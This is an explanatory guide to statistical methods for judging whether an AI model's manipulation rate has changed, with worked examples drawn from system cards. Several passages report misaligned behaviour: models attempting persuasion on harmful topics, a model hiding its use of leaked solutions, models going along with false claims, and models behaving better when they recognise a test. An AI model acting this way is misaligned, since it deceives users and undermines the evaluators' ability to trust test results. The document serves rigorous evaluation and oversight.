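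The HiBayES paper's rule for treating two models as equivalent is best ignored. Luettgau and colleagues treat them as equivalent if the narrower of their intervals lies entirely inside the wider one. But a very small test produces an interval so wide that almost any other model's would fit inside it, even if the models differ.

### A change too large for noise

Some changes are large enough to see without a regression. In February 2026, Kowal, Timm and colleagues ran FAR.AI's persuasion test on newer models (*Revisiting Frontier LLMs' Attempts to Persuade on Extreme Topics*). Gemini 2.5 Pro had attempted persuasion on 35% of the plainly harmful topics, while Gemini 3 Pro did so on almost all of them.

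If "almost all" means 95 of the 100 topics, the gap is 60 points, or about 11 standard errors. If the topics are so closely related that they give only as much information as 20 unrelated ones, the gap is still about five standard errors. Seed noise doesn't explain the gap either. If versions varied with the 4.4-point standard deviation from the Greek experiment, two versions would typically differ by about 6 points, a tenth of this gap.

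The test conditions still matter. Gemini 3 Pro attempted persuasion on about 90% of the harmful topics with its reasoning setting on low, but on only about 25% with it on high, which is below the older model's 35%. Removing two sentences from the instructions, including one that described the exercise as research, gave a rate of 75%. The two models certainly behaved differently in FAR.AI's main comparison, but whether the newer one is worse in use depends partly on the reasoning setting people choose.

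The comparison also can't show a trend. A line fits any two points exactly, so no data is left to measure how much versions scatter around it. The 60-point gap could be the start of a steady rise, a single bad release, or one swing in a series that goes up and down.

The releases in between favour the last explanation. When Kowal and colleagues plotted the successive Gemini Pro releases in order, the rate rose and fell sharply with no overall direction. The apparent trend therefore depends on which release is the baseline. Gemini 3 Pro would look much less like a reversal if compared with the May 2025 version of Gemini 2.5 Pro, which had a very high rate on the harmful topics. In the smaller Flash models, the rate instead fell, from nearly 100% for Gemini 2.0 Flash to markedly below Gemini 3 Pro's rate for Gemini 3 Flash.

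Kowal and colleagues describe the GPT and Claude models as trending in the right direction, with GPT-5.1 and Claude Opus 4.5 both near zero on the harmful topics. A sudden step fits the evidence at least as well as a gradual trend. The researchers had shared their earlier results with OpenAI and Anthropic, and in preliminary tests the next major releases, GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1, were already near zero. A regression on release date would describe a step badly, because it would spread the fall over the whole period and predict rates below zero for later models. If a developer has deliberately fixed a known problem, that is a better reason to expect low rates in future than a line through a few scores.

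They also argue that Gemini 3 Pro is probably more effective, even though Google's own experiment with people found no significant gap between the two models, because the estimated odds of a change in belief roughly doubled. But some of the error bars covered nearly the whole chart, so the experiment offers little support for any particular size of change.

### Keep old models and old responses

A trend takes years to measure, and the test can change during that time. Companies withdraw old models, as Google did with the earlier versions of Gemini 2.5 Pro, and evaluators then can't rerun them on new items or settings. Kowal and colleagues had to compare the three versions on a slightly older set of topics because they had results from all three only on that set.

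The judge model may also become unavailable. Kowal and colleagues had five judge models grade the same GPT-4o conversations on the harmful topics, and the measured rate of persuasion attempts ranged from 56% to 65%. When another model played the user, the range was 57% to 74%. A developer that changed judges between its third and fourth generations could therefore produce a jump in the measured rate as large as several years of the trend in the example.

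Saving every response lets a new judge grade the whole series again, but it doesn't help when a simulated user has been withdrawn. The developer can run the old and new simulated users on at least one generation while both are available, and use the difference between their results to link the two parts of the series. The uncertainty of the slope should include the standard error of that difference. Running both on several generations is better, because the difference may vary from one model to another.

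## Fix the comparison and the decision rule in advance

A developer that saves model responses can regrade a whole series of models with a new judge. It can also analyse the same data in dozens of ways and report the version with the clearest trend. Researchers guard against this with pre-registration, a dated public record of the hypothesis, sample and analysis, made before anyone sees the data.

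### Choices made after seeing the results

A developer can arrive at a false trend without being dishonest, because each choice along the way looks reasonable. Simmons, Nelson and Simonsohn (2011) demonstrated this in *False-Positive Psychology* by playing 20 students either "When I'm Sixty-Four" by the Beatles or an instrumental piece. The Beatles listeners were nearly a year and a half younger according to their birth dates (p = 0.040). The researchers got this absurd result only by exploiting their freedom to make decisions about the data and the analysis as they went.

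"False-Positive Psychology" simulated studies of groups that did not differ. A 5% test raised a false alarm 9.5% of the time when the researcher measured two related outcomes and could report either one or their average. The rate was 7.7% when the researcher added ten people per group if the first test found no significant difference. It rose to 60.7% when the researcher could do both of these things and also choose whether to adjust for gender and whether to drop one of three groups.

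A manipulation test offers many possible comparisons. Suppose a judge model scores two models on ten indicators, such as false urgency and guilt, and the models don't actually differ. If the indicators are independent and each is tested at the 5% level, the chance that at least one shows a significant change is 1 − 0.95¹⁰, or 40%. Indicators graded from the same responses usually move together, which lowers the figure, but it stays above 5%. *Error control*, a chapter of Lakens's online statistics textbook, gives an extreme example of flexible scoring from psychology. Across 130 publications that used the same aggression task, in which participants blast a rival with noise, researchers scored it in 157 different ways.

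The developer could also compare its models on each of the four wordings separately, which gives up to a 19% chance of at least one false alarm. It could switch judges, which changed the measured rate by several points in Kowal and colleagues' tests. Dropping a few runs can also change the result. In the invented case, the newer model alone manipulated on 16 items and the older one alone on seven, which gives an exact p-value of 9.3%. If the developer discards two of those seven items because a response was cut short, the p-value falls to 2.7%. If it discards two of the 16 instead, the p-value rises to 19%. A developer with a model to release may well prefer the second result, so flexible analysis can hide a real rise as well as produce a false one.

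Studies that use language models involve choices that older sciences didn't have, such as the prompt and the model's settings. In *Mitigating LLM-based p-Hacking by Preregistering for the Next LLM*, Thomas, Gligorić and Shah (2026) asked models which of 100 peer reviews an AI had written. The reviews were from 2020, before chatbots were widely available. Across the 11 combinations of prompt and settings they tried, Claude Sonnet 4.6 flagged none of the reviews when given one at a time, but 11% to 13% when given batches of ten. Someone hoping to find AI-written reviews could report only the batch version, and rerunning it would probably give the same result.

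### Correct for several tests

The simplest protection against false positives from testing several indicators is to name one primary measure in advance, here the manipulation rate, and test it at the full 5% significance level. The other indicators are then tested together with a correction for multiple comparisons.

The Bonferroni correction divides the 5% threshold by the number of tests, so with five indicators each p-value must be below 1%. This keeps the chance of any false alarm at 5% or less, but it misses many real changes. Holm's method gives the same guarantee and misses fewer. It sorts the p-values from smallest to largest and compares the smallest with 5%/5, the next with 5%/4, then 5%/3, and so on, stopping at the first p-value that is above its threshold.

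A looser approach limits the false discovery rate, which is the expected share of false alarms among the changes that the developer reports. The usual method, Benjamini–Hochberg, compares the smallest of five p-values with 5% × 1/5, the second with 5% × 2/5, and so on. It then accepts the largest p-value that passes, along with all the smaller ones. Suppose the developer's five secondary indicators gave these results:

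| Indicator | p-value | Holm threshold | False-discovery threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| False urgency | 0.004 | 0.010 | 0.010 |
| Guilt | 0.011 | 0.0125 | 0.020 |
| Withheld facts | 0.020 | 0.0167 | 0.030 |
| Flattery | 0.045 | 0.025 | 0.040 |
| Invented evidence | 0.300 | 0.050 | 0.050 |

The change was significant for four indicators without a correction, three with the false-discovery method, two with Holm and one with Bonferroni. Holm suits indicators that could each trigger an alert on their own. The false-discovery method suits a first screening, where one false lead among many does little harm.

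The developer also has to decide beforehand which tests to group together when correcting for multiple comparisons. Klem and Peters, who pre-registered their comparison of apps and APIs, corrected the 12 tests that relied on a judge model as one family and the four that didn't as another. A single family of 16 would have been stricter. Jittham reports no correction for the many tests in the scaffolding study, and Akbulut and colleagues left their cue correlations uncorrected, so an isolated significant result from either is weak evidence.

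### Correct for looking early

A developer that tests in batches may want to stop as soon as the answer is clear, but each extra check with an ordinary 5% test raises the chance of a false alarm. Simmons and colleagues simulated a researcher who started with ten people per group, tested again after adding each person per group, and stopped when the result was significant or each group reached 50. The false-alarm rate was 22%. They cite a survey in which about 70% of behavioural scientists admitted deciding when to stop by looking at interim results.

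Medical researchers have long had ways to correct for repeated looks at the data. In 1974 Klim McPherson published a table of stricter thresholds for doctors, as *Long overdue recognition of Klim McPherson's 1974 article on sequential analysis* recounts. Pocock's method, from the same decade, uses one stricter threshold at every look. With two evenly spaced looks, the p-value at either look must be below 2.9% instead of 5% to count as significant, which requires a gap of 2.18 standard errors instead of 1.96. With five looks, the threshold is 1.6%.

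Suppose the developer plans a test with 320 new scenarios, one wording each and four runs per model, and wants to check the results once at the halfway point. Under the variances assumed earlier, the standard error of the gap is 2.4 points after 160 scenarios and 1.7 points at the end. If the developer used the ordinary threshold both times, the false-alarm rate would be 8.3%. Pocock's method requires a gap of at least 5.2 points at the halfway point or 3.7 points at the end. Without the early check, 3.3 points would be enough at the end, so the option to stop early raises the final threshold by about 0.4 points.

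Arviv, Greenewald and colleagues (2026), in *Stop Guessing When to Stop Testing*, apply Pocock's method to AI evaluation. Across 206 models on a public leaderboard, stopping once the confidence interval narrowed to 2.5 points either way cut the evaluation cost by 80%. Their method requires independent observations and a fixed number of looks, so a developer with several wordings per scenario should add whole scenarios at each stage. The savings may be smaller for manipulation. Successive versions of one model are often close, and *Are We Testing Too Much?* (2026), a survey of ways to shorten AI tests, reports that comparing two close models may take almost the full benchmark.

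Newer methods let researchers check the results after every grade. In *Optimal Labelling Designs for Sequential Decisions on Language Model Updates*, Zhou, Xie and Liu (2026) treat each test as a series of bets against the hypothesis that nothing important has changed. The test starts with a wealth of 1 and bets on each new human label. If the hypothesis is true, the wealth isn't expected to grow, so the chance that it *ever* reaches 20 is at most 1 in 20. A researcher who declares a change only when the wealth reaches 20 can therefore stop at any time without raising the false-alarm rate above 5%. Zhou, Xie and Liu require a wealth of 40 because they run several tests at once. They use a judge model's grades to help choose which responses people should label next. In their experiments on updates to question-answering systems and language models, this method needed fewer human labels than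 the alternatives they tried. It samples from a fixed pool of prompts, so its results apply only to that pool.

A valid stopping rule does not prevent false alarms caused by other choices in the analysis. *The Dark Side of Sequential Testing* simulated a researcher who used a proper sequential test but also ran parallel analyses, dropped outliers or changed the expected effect size. Single tricks and moderate combinations raised the false-alarm rate from 5% to between 6% and 19%.

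### Risen, unchanged or undecided

An ordinary significance test can't establish that nothing has changed. *Equivalence Tests* (Lakens, 2017) recommends using an equivalence test instead. This test assumes that the change is at least as large as some margin and checks whether the data rule that out. The usual version consists of two one-sided tests, one against a rise as large as the margin and one against a fall as large. If both p-values are below 5%, we can conclude that the change is smaller than the margin in either direction. This is the same as checking whether the 90% confidence interval lies entirely within the margin.

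Isager and Fitzgerald (2024), in *Three-Sided Testing to Establish Practical Significance*, combine this with tests for changes larger than the margin. For the developer's 5-point margin, the rules are:

- Risen, if the whole 95% interval is above +5 points. (If it is all below −5, the rate has fallen.)
- Unchanged within the margin, if the whole 90% interval is between −5 and +5.
- Undecided, in every other case.

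The two intervals differ because the possible mistakes differ. If the true change is inside the margin, the developer could wrongly report either a rise or a fall, so each mistake gets half of the 5% risk. If the true change is outside the margin, it can only be on one side, so the developer can use the full 5% on each side when testing for "unchanged".

The developer's first test found a 7.5-point rise with a clustered standard error of 5.2 points. The table applies the rules to that result and to three possible results from the larger test, which has a standard error of 1.7 points if the developer doesn't look at the results early.

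| Observed rise | 95% interval | 90% interval | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7.5 (first test) | −2.7 to +17.7 | −1.1 to +16.1 | Undecided |
| 2.0 | −1.3 to +5.3 | −0.8 to +4.8 | Unchanged |
| 4.0 | +0.7 to +7.3 | +1.2 to +6.8 | Undecided |
| 9.5 | +6.2 to +12.8 | +6.7 to +12.3 | Risen |

With a standard error of 5.2 points, the first test could not have given the verdict "unchanged", because even an observed gap of zero would have had a 90% interval from −8.6 to +8.6. A verdict of "risen" would have taken an observed gap of more than 15 points. Under a plain significance test, a developer that wants a reassuring result has an incentive to run a tiny test and report no significant rise. The three-way rule removes that incentive, because a tiny test that doesn't show a rise comes back undecided.

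In the third row, the manipulation rate has almost certainly risen, but the rise may be smaller or larger than 5 points. Isager and Fitzgerald recommend also reporting the ordinary test against zero, which would make the rise clear. A release can also be labelled "unchanged" when its rate has risen slightly, so three releases that each add 4 points could all get that label while the rate climbs from 22.5% to 34.5%. Comparing each release with one fixed older model, as well as with its predecessor, would show the cumulative rise.

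The margin has to be set before the data are collected, because a margin chosen afterwards can be made wide enough to fit the result. With a margin of 17 points, for example, the first test's result would count as unchanged. Isager and Fitzgerald call choosing the margin the hardest part of the method and advise against generic benchmarks for small and large effects. The developer chose 5 points because a larger rise would delay the release. That margin would make no sense for a behaviour that occurs 1% of the time, because a fivefold increase could count as unchanged.

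### A plan for the next release

The developer can now write a plan for comparing its next model with the current one, which scored 22.5%.

| What to fix | The developer's entry |
|---|---|
| Models and settings | Exact versions of the next model, the current one and the older one that scored 15%; the temperature and standing instructions that users will get; the same servers, with runs alternating between models |
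| Items | 320 new scenarios, one wording each, locked before anyone tests the next model on them |
| Runs | Four per item and model |
| Judge | One named version with its full prompt; two people also grade a random 100 responses per model without knowing which model wrote them |
| Primary measure | Manipulation rate, averaged over the runs of each item |
| Exclusions | Rerun a blank or cut-off response once, then drop the item for all models; count refusals as not manipulative; report the result with and without exclusions |
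| Analysis | Paired difference between the next model and the current one, with the standard error calculated from item averages; the same comparison with the older model, to catch slow drift |
| Smallest change that matters | 5 points |
| Stopping rule | One look after 160 scenarios; stop only if the rate has risen beyond the margin, using 2.18 standard errors at both looks |
| Secondary measures | Five named indicators, with Holm's correction; everything else is exploratory |
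| Action | Risen: full review. Undecided: no release until a second test on new scenarios. Unchanged: no further testing |

If nothing has changed, this test has about an 81% chance of giving the result "unchanged". The true rise must be about 10 points for the test to have an 80% chance of giving the result "risen". If the true rise is exactly 5 points, the result will be undecided more than 90% of the time, so the action for an undecided result matters as much as the actions for the other two results. Requiring a second test after an undecided result is cautious, and about one harmless release in five would need one.

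The second test has to be separate, with its own plan and analysis. In Isager and Fitzgerald's worked example, a company keeps collecting data until it reaches a significant conclusion, which would raise the false-alarm rate unless the company corrected for checking the results repeatedly.

Several rows follow a template for experiments on language models by Thomas and colleagues, who also ask for a definition of a valid output, a rule for abandoning a model that produces too many invalid ones, and a plan in case a model is withdrawn. Kaur asks developers to register the harm categories, the rates their tests can detect, the sampling method and the decision criteria before they decide whether to deploy.

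A company may not want to publish its scenarios, because models could later train on them. It can instead publish a hash, which is a short code calculated from the file. Editing even one character of the file changes the code. *When Model Rankings Move Without Model Change* (2026) fixed its plan this way on 3 October 2026 and kept a dated log of every later change, including training runs added after that date. A company could also give the plan to an outside body. *STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025), a reporting standard for tests of chemical and biological risk, asks developers to state what results would have changed their conclusion. For full credit, they must also state whether they registered those interpretations beforehand, publicly or with a credible third party.

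A dated plan helps only if the date comes before the results. The plan for *Frontier Lag* (2026), an audit of academic AI testing, was time-stamped before the manuscript went online. A time stamp from before data collection would be stronger evidence that the plan was fixed in advance, although the audit does list its departures from the plan.

### Does pre-registration change results?

Some of the evidence for planning the analysis in advance comes from registered reports, studies whose plans a journal reviews and accepts or rejects before anyone knows the results. *An Excess of Positive Results* (Scheel, Schijen and Lakens, 2021) found that the results supported the first hypothesis in 44% of 71 registered reports and 96% of 152 ordinary psychology papers. Scheel and colleagues think less selective publication and fewer false alarms in registered reports plausibly explain part of the gap.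 However, researchers chose the format themselves, and some may have used it for riskier hypotheses.

Pre-registration without that early review has a weaker record. A comparison of 193 pre-registered psychology studies with 193 similar studies that were not pre-registered found almost the same share of positive results, 69% and 68%. But the pre-registered studies were better planned. More of them included an advance power calculation (55% against 23%), and their median sample was larger (216 against 116). This suggests that a developer's plan mainly improves the test itself, and that preventing selective reporting also requires a commitment to publish the result whatever it is.

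Thomas and colleagues tested a stricter version of preregistration for language models. A researcher registers the prompt, settings and analysis, then runs them on the first suitable model released afterwards, so nobody could have tuned the prompt to that model. The team registered its own experiment in March 2026. Of the seven combinations of prompt and settings that had produced false findings on the previous model, six did not do so on the next one, Grok 4.20.

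Part of that success comes from chance findings disappearing. Six of the seven came from a task in which models guessed which of two days' food had fewer calories. The second day was the correct answer half the time, and a false finding meant that a model chose the second day for at least 53 of 100 pairs. Random guessing would reach 53 about 31% of the time, so roughly 69% of chance findings would vanish on any retest. Across all the models in that task, 73% vanished. The experiment is therefore better evidence for retesting than for the idea that tricks rarely transfer between models.

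Klem and Peters provide an example of a registered AI evaluation. They calculated the sample size beforehand, published the analysis plan, and labelled an extra check on the emotional tone of the prompts as post hoc, meaning they thought of it afterwards. Others are working on general templates, and *Evaluation Cards* (2026) cites one called PREP-Eval, a pre-registration protocol for AI evaluations.

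### Fast releases and exploration

A developer can write one standing plan and change only the version names at each release. This addresses the most common practical objection, that new models appear too quickly for anyone to register a plan each time. Frequent releases help outside researchers by shortening the wait for a new model to test. Thomas and colleagues calculated that someone who registered a plan on a random day between August 2025 and May 2026 would have waited 14.5 days on average for the next suitable model from four large companies.

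The developer can keep the same plan for each release but should use new scenarios. Once it has seen which scenarios its model failed, it may train the next model to handle them, and the score will then fall even if the model manipulates just as much elsewhere. The developer could write 960 scenarios at the start and use a new set of 320 at each of three releases, running the older models on each new set as well. Kaur proposes that independent bodies hold such test sets under controlled access.

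Some changes to a standing plan are unavoidable, for instance when a company withdraws the judge model. The developer should record each change with its date.

A fixed plan still leaves the developer free to look for unexpected results in the same responses, because it restricts only which results count as confirmed. Thomas and colleagues treated the first model after registration as their confirmatory test and the five that followed as exploratory. Suppose the developer screens ten extra indicators after the main test and finds that appeals to guilt have risen. It can report this as an exploratory finding and make guilt the primary measure of a new test on unused scenarios. If nothing has really changed, screening ten independent indicators at the 5% level produces an average of 0.5 false alarms. Only one false alarm in 40 would be significant again in the same direction on new scenarios,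 so a false finding would survive both steps in about one release in 80.

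## Check a published claim that manipulation has risen or fallen

People outside a company usually see only a sentence and a chart about a new model, so they often have to work out for themselves how uncertain a result is. *Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 445 papers that introduced new tests of language models at six leading conferences between 2018 and 2024. Only 71 of them (16.0%) used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare results. Arawjo cites this survey.

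The 16% is approximate. Twenty-nine experts classified the papers, and when two of them checked the same paper, their agreement across all the questions was only moderate (0.52, where 1 is perfect and 0 is what guessing would give). The review also covers few of the system cards that companies publish with their models, where most claims about a new model's manipulation appear.

### Find out what the test counted

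The check starts with exactly what was claimed. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Opus 5.5* (2026) reports the best scores of any model to date on the company's automated behavioural audit. That claim covers the audit as a whole, and a model can lead overall while doing worse on sycophancy.

The next things to check are the number of scenarios, the number of items written from them and the number of runs per item. If the report gives only a total, such as "4,000 conversations", the number of independent scenarios could be far smaller.

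Both models' scores should come from the same document. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) warns that scores from earlier cards generally aren't comparable, because the company changes its policies, graders and datasets. Anthropic's audit has changed too. *Automated Behavioral Audit*, a summary of an earlier version, describes 2,300 sessions per model from about 1,150 scenarios. By September 2026 the company was running about 4,100 sessions from 2,100 scenarios.

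The next step is to turn the percentages back into counts. A rate of 22.5% on 120 items means 27 manipulative responses. If the report gives no sample size, the decimals still rule out some sample sizes. A rate of 70.1% needs at least 67 trials, because 47/67 is the fraction with the smallest denominator that rounds to it. A rate of 15% could come from 20 trials, 3 of them manipulative.

### Rebuild the interval

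Suppose the developer in the invented case had published only that its model's manipulation rate rose from 15% to 22.5% on 120 items. A reader could calculate the unpaired standard error, multiply it by the square root of a plausible design effect, and see whether the conclusion changes.

| Assumption about the 120 items | Design effect | Standard error | 95% interval for the rise |
|---|---|---|---|
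| All unrelated | 1 | 5.0 points | −2.3 to +17.3 |
| Four wordings per scenario, correlation 0.25 | 1.75 | 6.6 points | −5.5 to +20.5 |
| Four wordings that always give the same result | 4 | 10.0 points | −12.2 to +27.2 |

All three intervals include zero, so the published numbers don't establish a rise. The developer's own data might, because pairing the two models' grades on each item can narrow the interval. If those grades had a correlation of 0.7 and the items were unrelated, the interval would run from about +2 to +13.

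If the report gives the number of items but not the rates, a reader can still calculate the largest margin that chance could plausibly produce:

worst-case margin = 1.39 × √( design effect / *n* )

Here *n* is the number of items per model. The formula assumes rates near 50%, where scores vary most, so a gap wider than this margin is significant whatever the rates are, unless one model tends to manipulate on the items where the other doesn't.

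You can also calculate the standard error from a published gap and its p-value. A 5-point gap with a p-value of 0.03 is 2.17 standard errors wide, so the standard error is about 2.3 points.

### Check the error bars and the choice of measure

Error bars reveal the sample size that the developer assumed. For 95% intervals,

implied number of independent responses = 3.84 × *p* (1 − *p*) / margin²

Suppose a chart shows a rate of 15% with bars extending 2 percentage points either way. The bars imply about 1,220 independent responses if they are 95% intervals, or about 320 if they are standard errors. A test of 120 items with ten runs each has 1,200 responses, so 95% bars this narrow would mean the developer counted repeated runs as new items.

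A reader can check whether the developer chose the measure beforehand by looking for a dated plan, or for the same measure with the same definition in the previous card. Without either, the reader should assume the developer could have highlighted any of its measures and apply a stricter threshold.

A reader should also hold good and bad news to the same statistical standard. OpenAI's overview calls GPT-6 Astra "significantly safer in higher-risk scenarios" without giving an interval, but when the model did worse on one image test, the card describes the regression as not statistically significant. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5 notes that a slightly lower score on election integrity was within the margin of error, but adds no such note to a slightly better score on political even-handedness. Two examples don't establish a habit, and both companies also report some regressions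 plainly.

The last step is to write down the strongest claim that the evidence supports. In the invented example, the newer model manipulated more often on these 120 items, and its rate on similar items could be from several percentage points lower than the older model's to about 20 points higher.

### Sycophancy in Claude Mythos 5.1

Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, which are one model with two levels of safeguards, reports that Mythos 5.1 is less sycophantic than earlier models. The evidence comes from its behavioural audit, in which an investigator model probes the tested model in simulated scenarios and a judge model scores each session out of 10 on several dozen measures.

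The card gives the number of sessions and scenarios, the definition of sycophancy, the judge (Claude Mythos 5), and 95% intervals for each model's average score. The section on the audit doesn't name a primary measure, give an interval for the *difference* between models, or explain whether the intervals account for sessions that share a scenario.

A reader can still bound the sampling error. Scores between 0 and 10 can't have a standard deviation above 5. Even with that standard deviation, and even if the two sessions from each scenario always got the same score, a gap of 0.3 points between two models would be significant. A Bonferroni correction for the roughly 60 measures the section defines raises the threshold to about 0.5 points. With a more realistic standard deviation of 2, the thresholds are about 0.1 points without the correction and 0.2 with it. The reader can compare these with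 the gap between the bars on the chart.

With this many sessions, bias in the judge is a bigger concern than chance. Anthropic found that Mythos 5.1 grades transcripts about 0.1 points more leniently when told that Claude wrote them. That bias wouldn't affect a comparison between two Claude models, but other biases of that size could.

The averages can also hide a real change, because the judge scores every session on every measure, including sessions with no opening for flattery. If only one session in 20 has such an opening, a 2-point rise in those sessions moves the average by 0.1. Anthropic cautions that the scores are useful mainly for comparing models. If the gap on the chart is wider than 0.5 points, the chart supports only the claim that Mythos 5.1 was less sycophantic on these scenarios, as judged by Mythos 5.

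### Honesty rose in one test and fell in another

According to the same card, Mythos 5.1 was somewhat more honest than earlier models in the audit but less honest on MASK, which tests whether a model contradicts its own stated beliefs under pressure. These results are compatible because the tests measure different things. The audit's measure of user deception counts only unprompted deception. In MASK, the user or the developer's instructions push the model to assert something false, and Mythos 5.1 more often went along with claims such as that the moon landing was faked.

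The MASK chart gives a sample size of 904, so the worst-case margin is 4.6 points if the prompts are unrelated, or 6.5 with a design effect of 2. Some allowance for related prompts seems sensible, since the card's examples of failures include "various claims about the Denver airport". If the honesty rates were near 90%, the margins would be about 2.8 and 3.9 points. Anthropic also read the model's reasoning and found that the model recognised the claims as false but considered them harmless, which makes chance a less likely explanation for the result.

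A third test measured deception by omission. Anthropic gave models coding tasks whose solutions had leaked into the files, and checked whether the models disclosed using the leaked solutions. Mythos 5.1 used one without disclosing it 70.1% of the time. The text gives no sample size, but if 70.1% is a simple share of trials, there were at least 67. With 67 per model, the 95% interval for Mythos 5.1 would run from 58% to 80%, and another model's rate would have to differ by about 15 points for the gap to be significant.

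Mythos 5.1 scored worse than three earlier Claude models and better than three others. Anthropic notes that the differences from the first three are not significant because the sample is small, but gives no such warning about the other three. The test supports the claim that Mythos 5.1 usually keeps quiet about a leaked answer, but it can't rank the model against its predecessors unless the gaps are large.

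### Half as many flags for GPT-6 Astra

OpenAI ran a simulation on more than 54,000 internal tasks for Codex, its coding agent. GPT-6 Astra received roughly half as many flags for higher-severity misaligned behaviour as its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. That category is broader than manipulation, so even if the fall weren't due to chance, it wouldn't show that Astra manipulates people less.

The overview gives the number of tasks and the ratio but not the number of flags, and for rare events the precision depends almost entirely on the number of flags. If Sol received *a* flags and Astra *b* on the same number of tasks, a rough 95% interval comes from multiplying and dividing *b*/*a* by

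e^( 1.96 × √( 1/*a* + 1/*b* ) )

| Flags for Sol and Astra | Astra's flags as a share of Sol's | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| 10 and 5 | 50% | 17% to 146% |
| 28 and 14 | 50% | 26% to 95% |
| 200 and 100 | 50% | 39% to 64% |

The fall is statistically significant if Sol received at least about 28 flags and Astra 14, which would be one flag per 1,900 tasks for Sol. If flags come in groups, for example because many tasks involve the same faulty tool, significance would take about twice as many flags. A reader who finds the counts can quickly check whether the fall is significant. Without them, the evidence supports only the claim that Astra received fewer flags in this simulation.

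### Influence campaigns without scores

Anthropic's test of influence campaigns comes closer to measuring manipulation. It assesses how well a model can plan and run a simulated covert operation, using a "helpful-only" version without the usual safeguards. In July 2026, Anthropic placed Claude Opus 5 well below the capability needed to run such an operation autonomously. In September, Mythos 5.1 scored within the range associated with the company's Tier 2 threshold for harmful manipulation. Three weeks later, Opus 5.5 scored above Opus 5 and slightly below Mythos 5.1.

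The summaries of the two September cards give this ranking but no scores or numbers of runs, so a reader can't calculate an interval. More runs might not help much, because Anthropic considers the test saturated: scores are so close to the maximum that it can no longer separate strong models. A more capable successor could score the same as Mythos 5.1, so a report of "no rise" would mean very little. Anthropic classified the Mythos 5.1 result as inconclusive, partly because of this saturation and partly because the targets were simulated, and the evidence doesn't support a stronger conclusion.

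### Models that notice the test

A manipulation score can also fall because a model recognises tests more often and behaves better in them. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026), a post on the forum LessWrong, examines the system card for Claude Mythos 5.2, released in November. Using tools that read a model's internal activity, Anthropic found that awareness of being tested shaped a choice in 43% of audit transcripts for Mythos 5.2 and 36% for Opus 5.5. That rise would be statistically significant with about 370 independent transcripts per model.

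The post criticises Anthropic for giving little or no estimate of how this awareness changes the model's behaviour. A reader can put a rough limit on the effect by assuming that a model never manipulates when it recognises a test and otherwise behaves as before. If recognition rises from 36% to 43% of sessions, the sessions in which the model might manipulate fall from 64% to 57%, so the measured manipulation rate shows a relative fall of 11%. This awareness alone would not explain a halving of the rate between the two models, provided that Anthropic's tools catch most of the recognition.

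### When a claim can do without full statistics

Developers have reasons to publish less statistical analysis than a statistician would like. Anthropic released Mythos 5.1, Opus 5.5 and Mythos 5.2 within ten weeks, and a separate analysis for each of 60 measures would make a card hard to read. Experts also learn things from reading transcripts that they couldn't learn from a score, as with the MASK result.

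These reasons are enough when a change is very large. With 100 items per model, in groups of four whose results always agree, the worst-case margin of error for the difference is 28 points. Kowal and colleagues found a 60-point jump between two Gemini models, which is more than twice that margin.

They are also good enough when several independent tests agree. Three tests that each give a one-sided p-value of 0.10 for a rise have a combined p-value of about 0.03 by Fisher's method, a standard way of pooling p-values. But tests in one system card often share a judge model, whose bias can push all their results in the same direction.

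Expert judgement is strongest on whether a model *can* do something. Kaur points out that a reproduced harmful output is evidence of a capability, and that no number of clean results can rule that capability out. One transcript of a model inventing a deadline to close a sale shows that the model can do this, but not whether it does it more often than its predecessor.

Developers have weak reasons for leaving out details about small changes. Calculating an interval takes minutes once the developer has stored the grades, so a tight schedule may justify a smaller test but not a missing sample size. Long lists of measures can go in an appendix or a data file. Anthropic left one audit observation out of the Mythos 5.1 card because it was within noise. That keeps the card short, but outsiders can't track slow drift over several releases if the developer never publishes such results.

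### What a report should publish

Bean and colleagues ask authors of new tests to report the sample size, justify its statistical power and give uncertainty estimates for all primary scores. For a claim that manipulation has risen or fallen, a report should include:

- the number of scenarios, items and runs for each model, and how many responses the developer excluded;
- the exact model versions, and whether the older model took the same test at the same time;
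- the gap between the models with its 95% interval, and the unit used for clustering;
- the smallest change that the test could reliably detect;
- the judge model's version and its agreement with human graders, separately for each tested model;
- every measure, including those that didn't change, with the primary one marked and the date on which the developer chose it;
- a file of grades with a code for each item and scenario, which lets others redo the analysis without seeing the prompts;
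- a dated log of corrections, like the one at the top of OpenAI's card.
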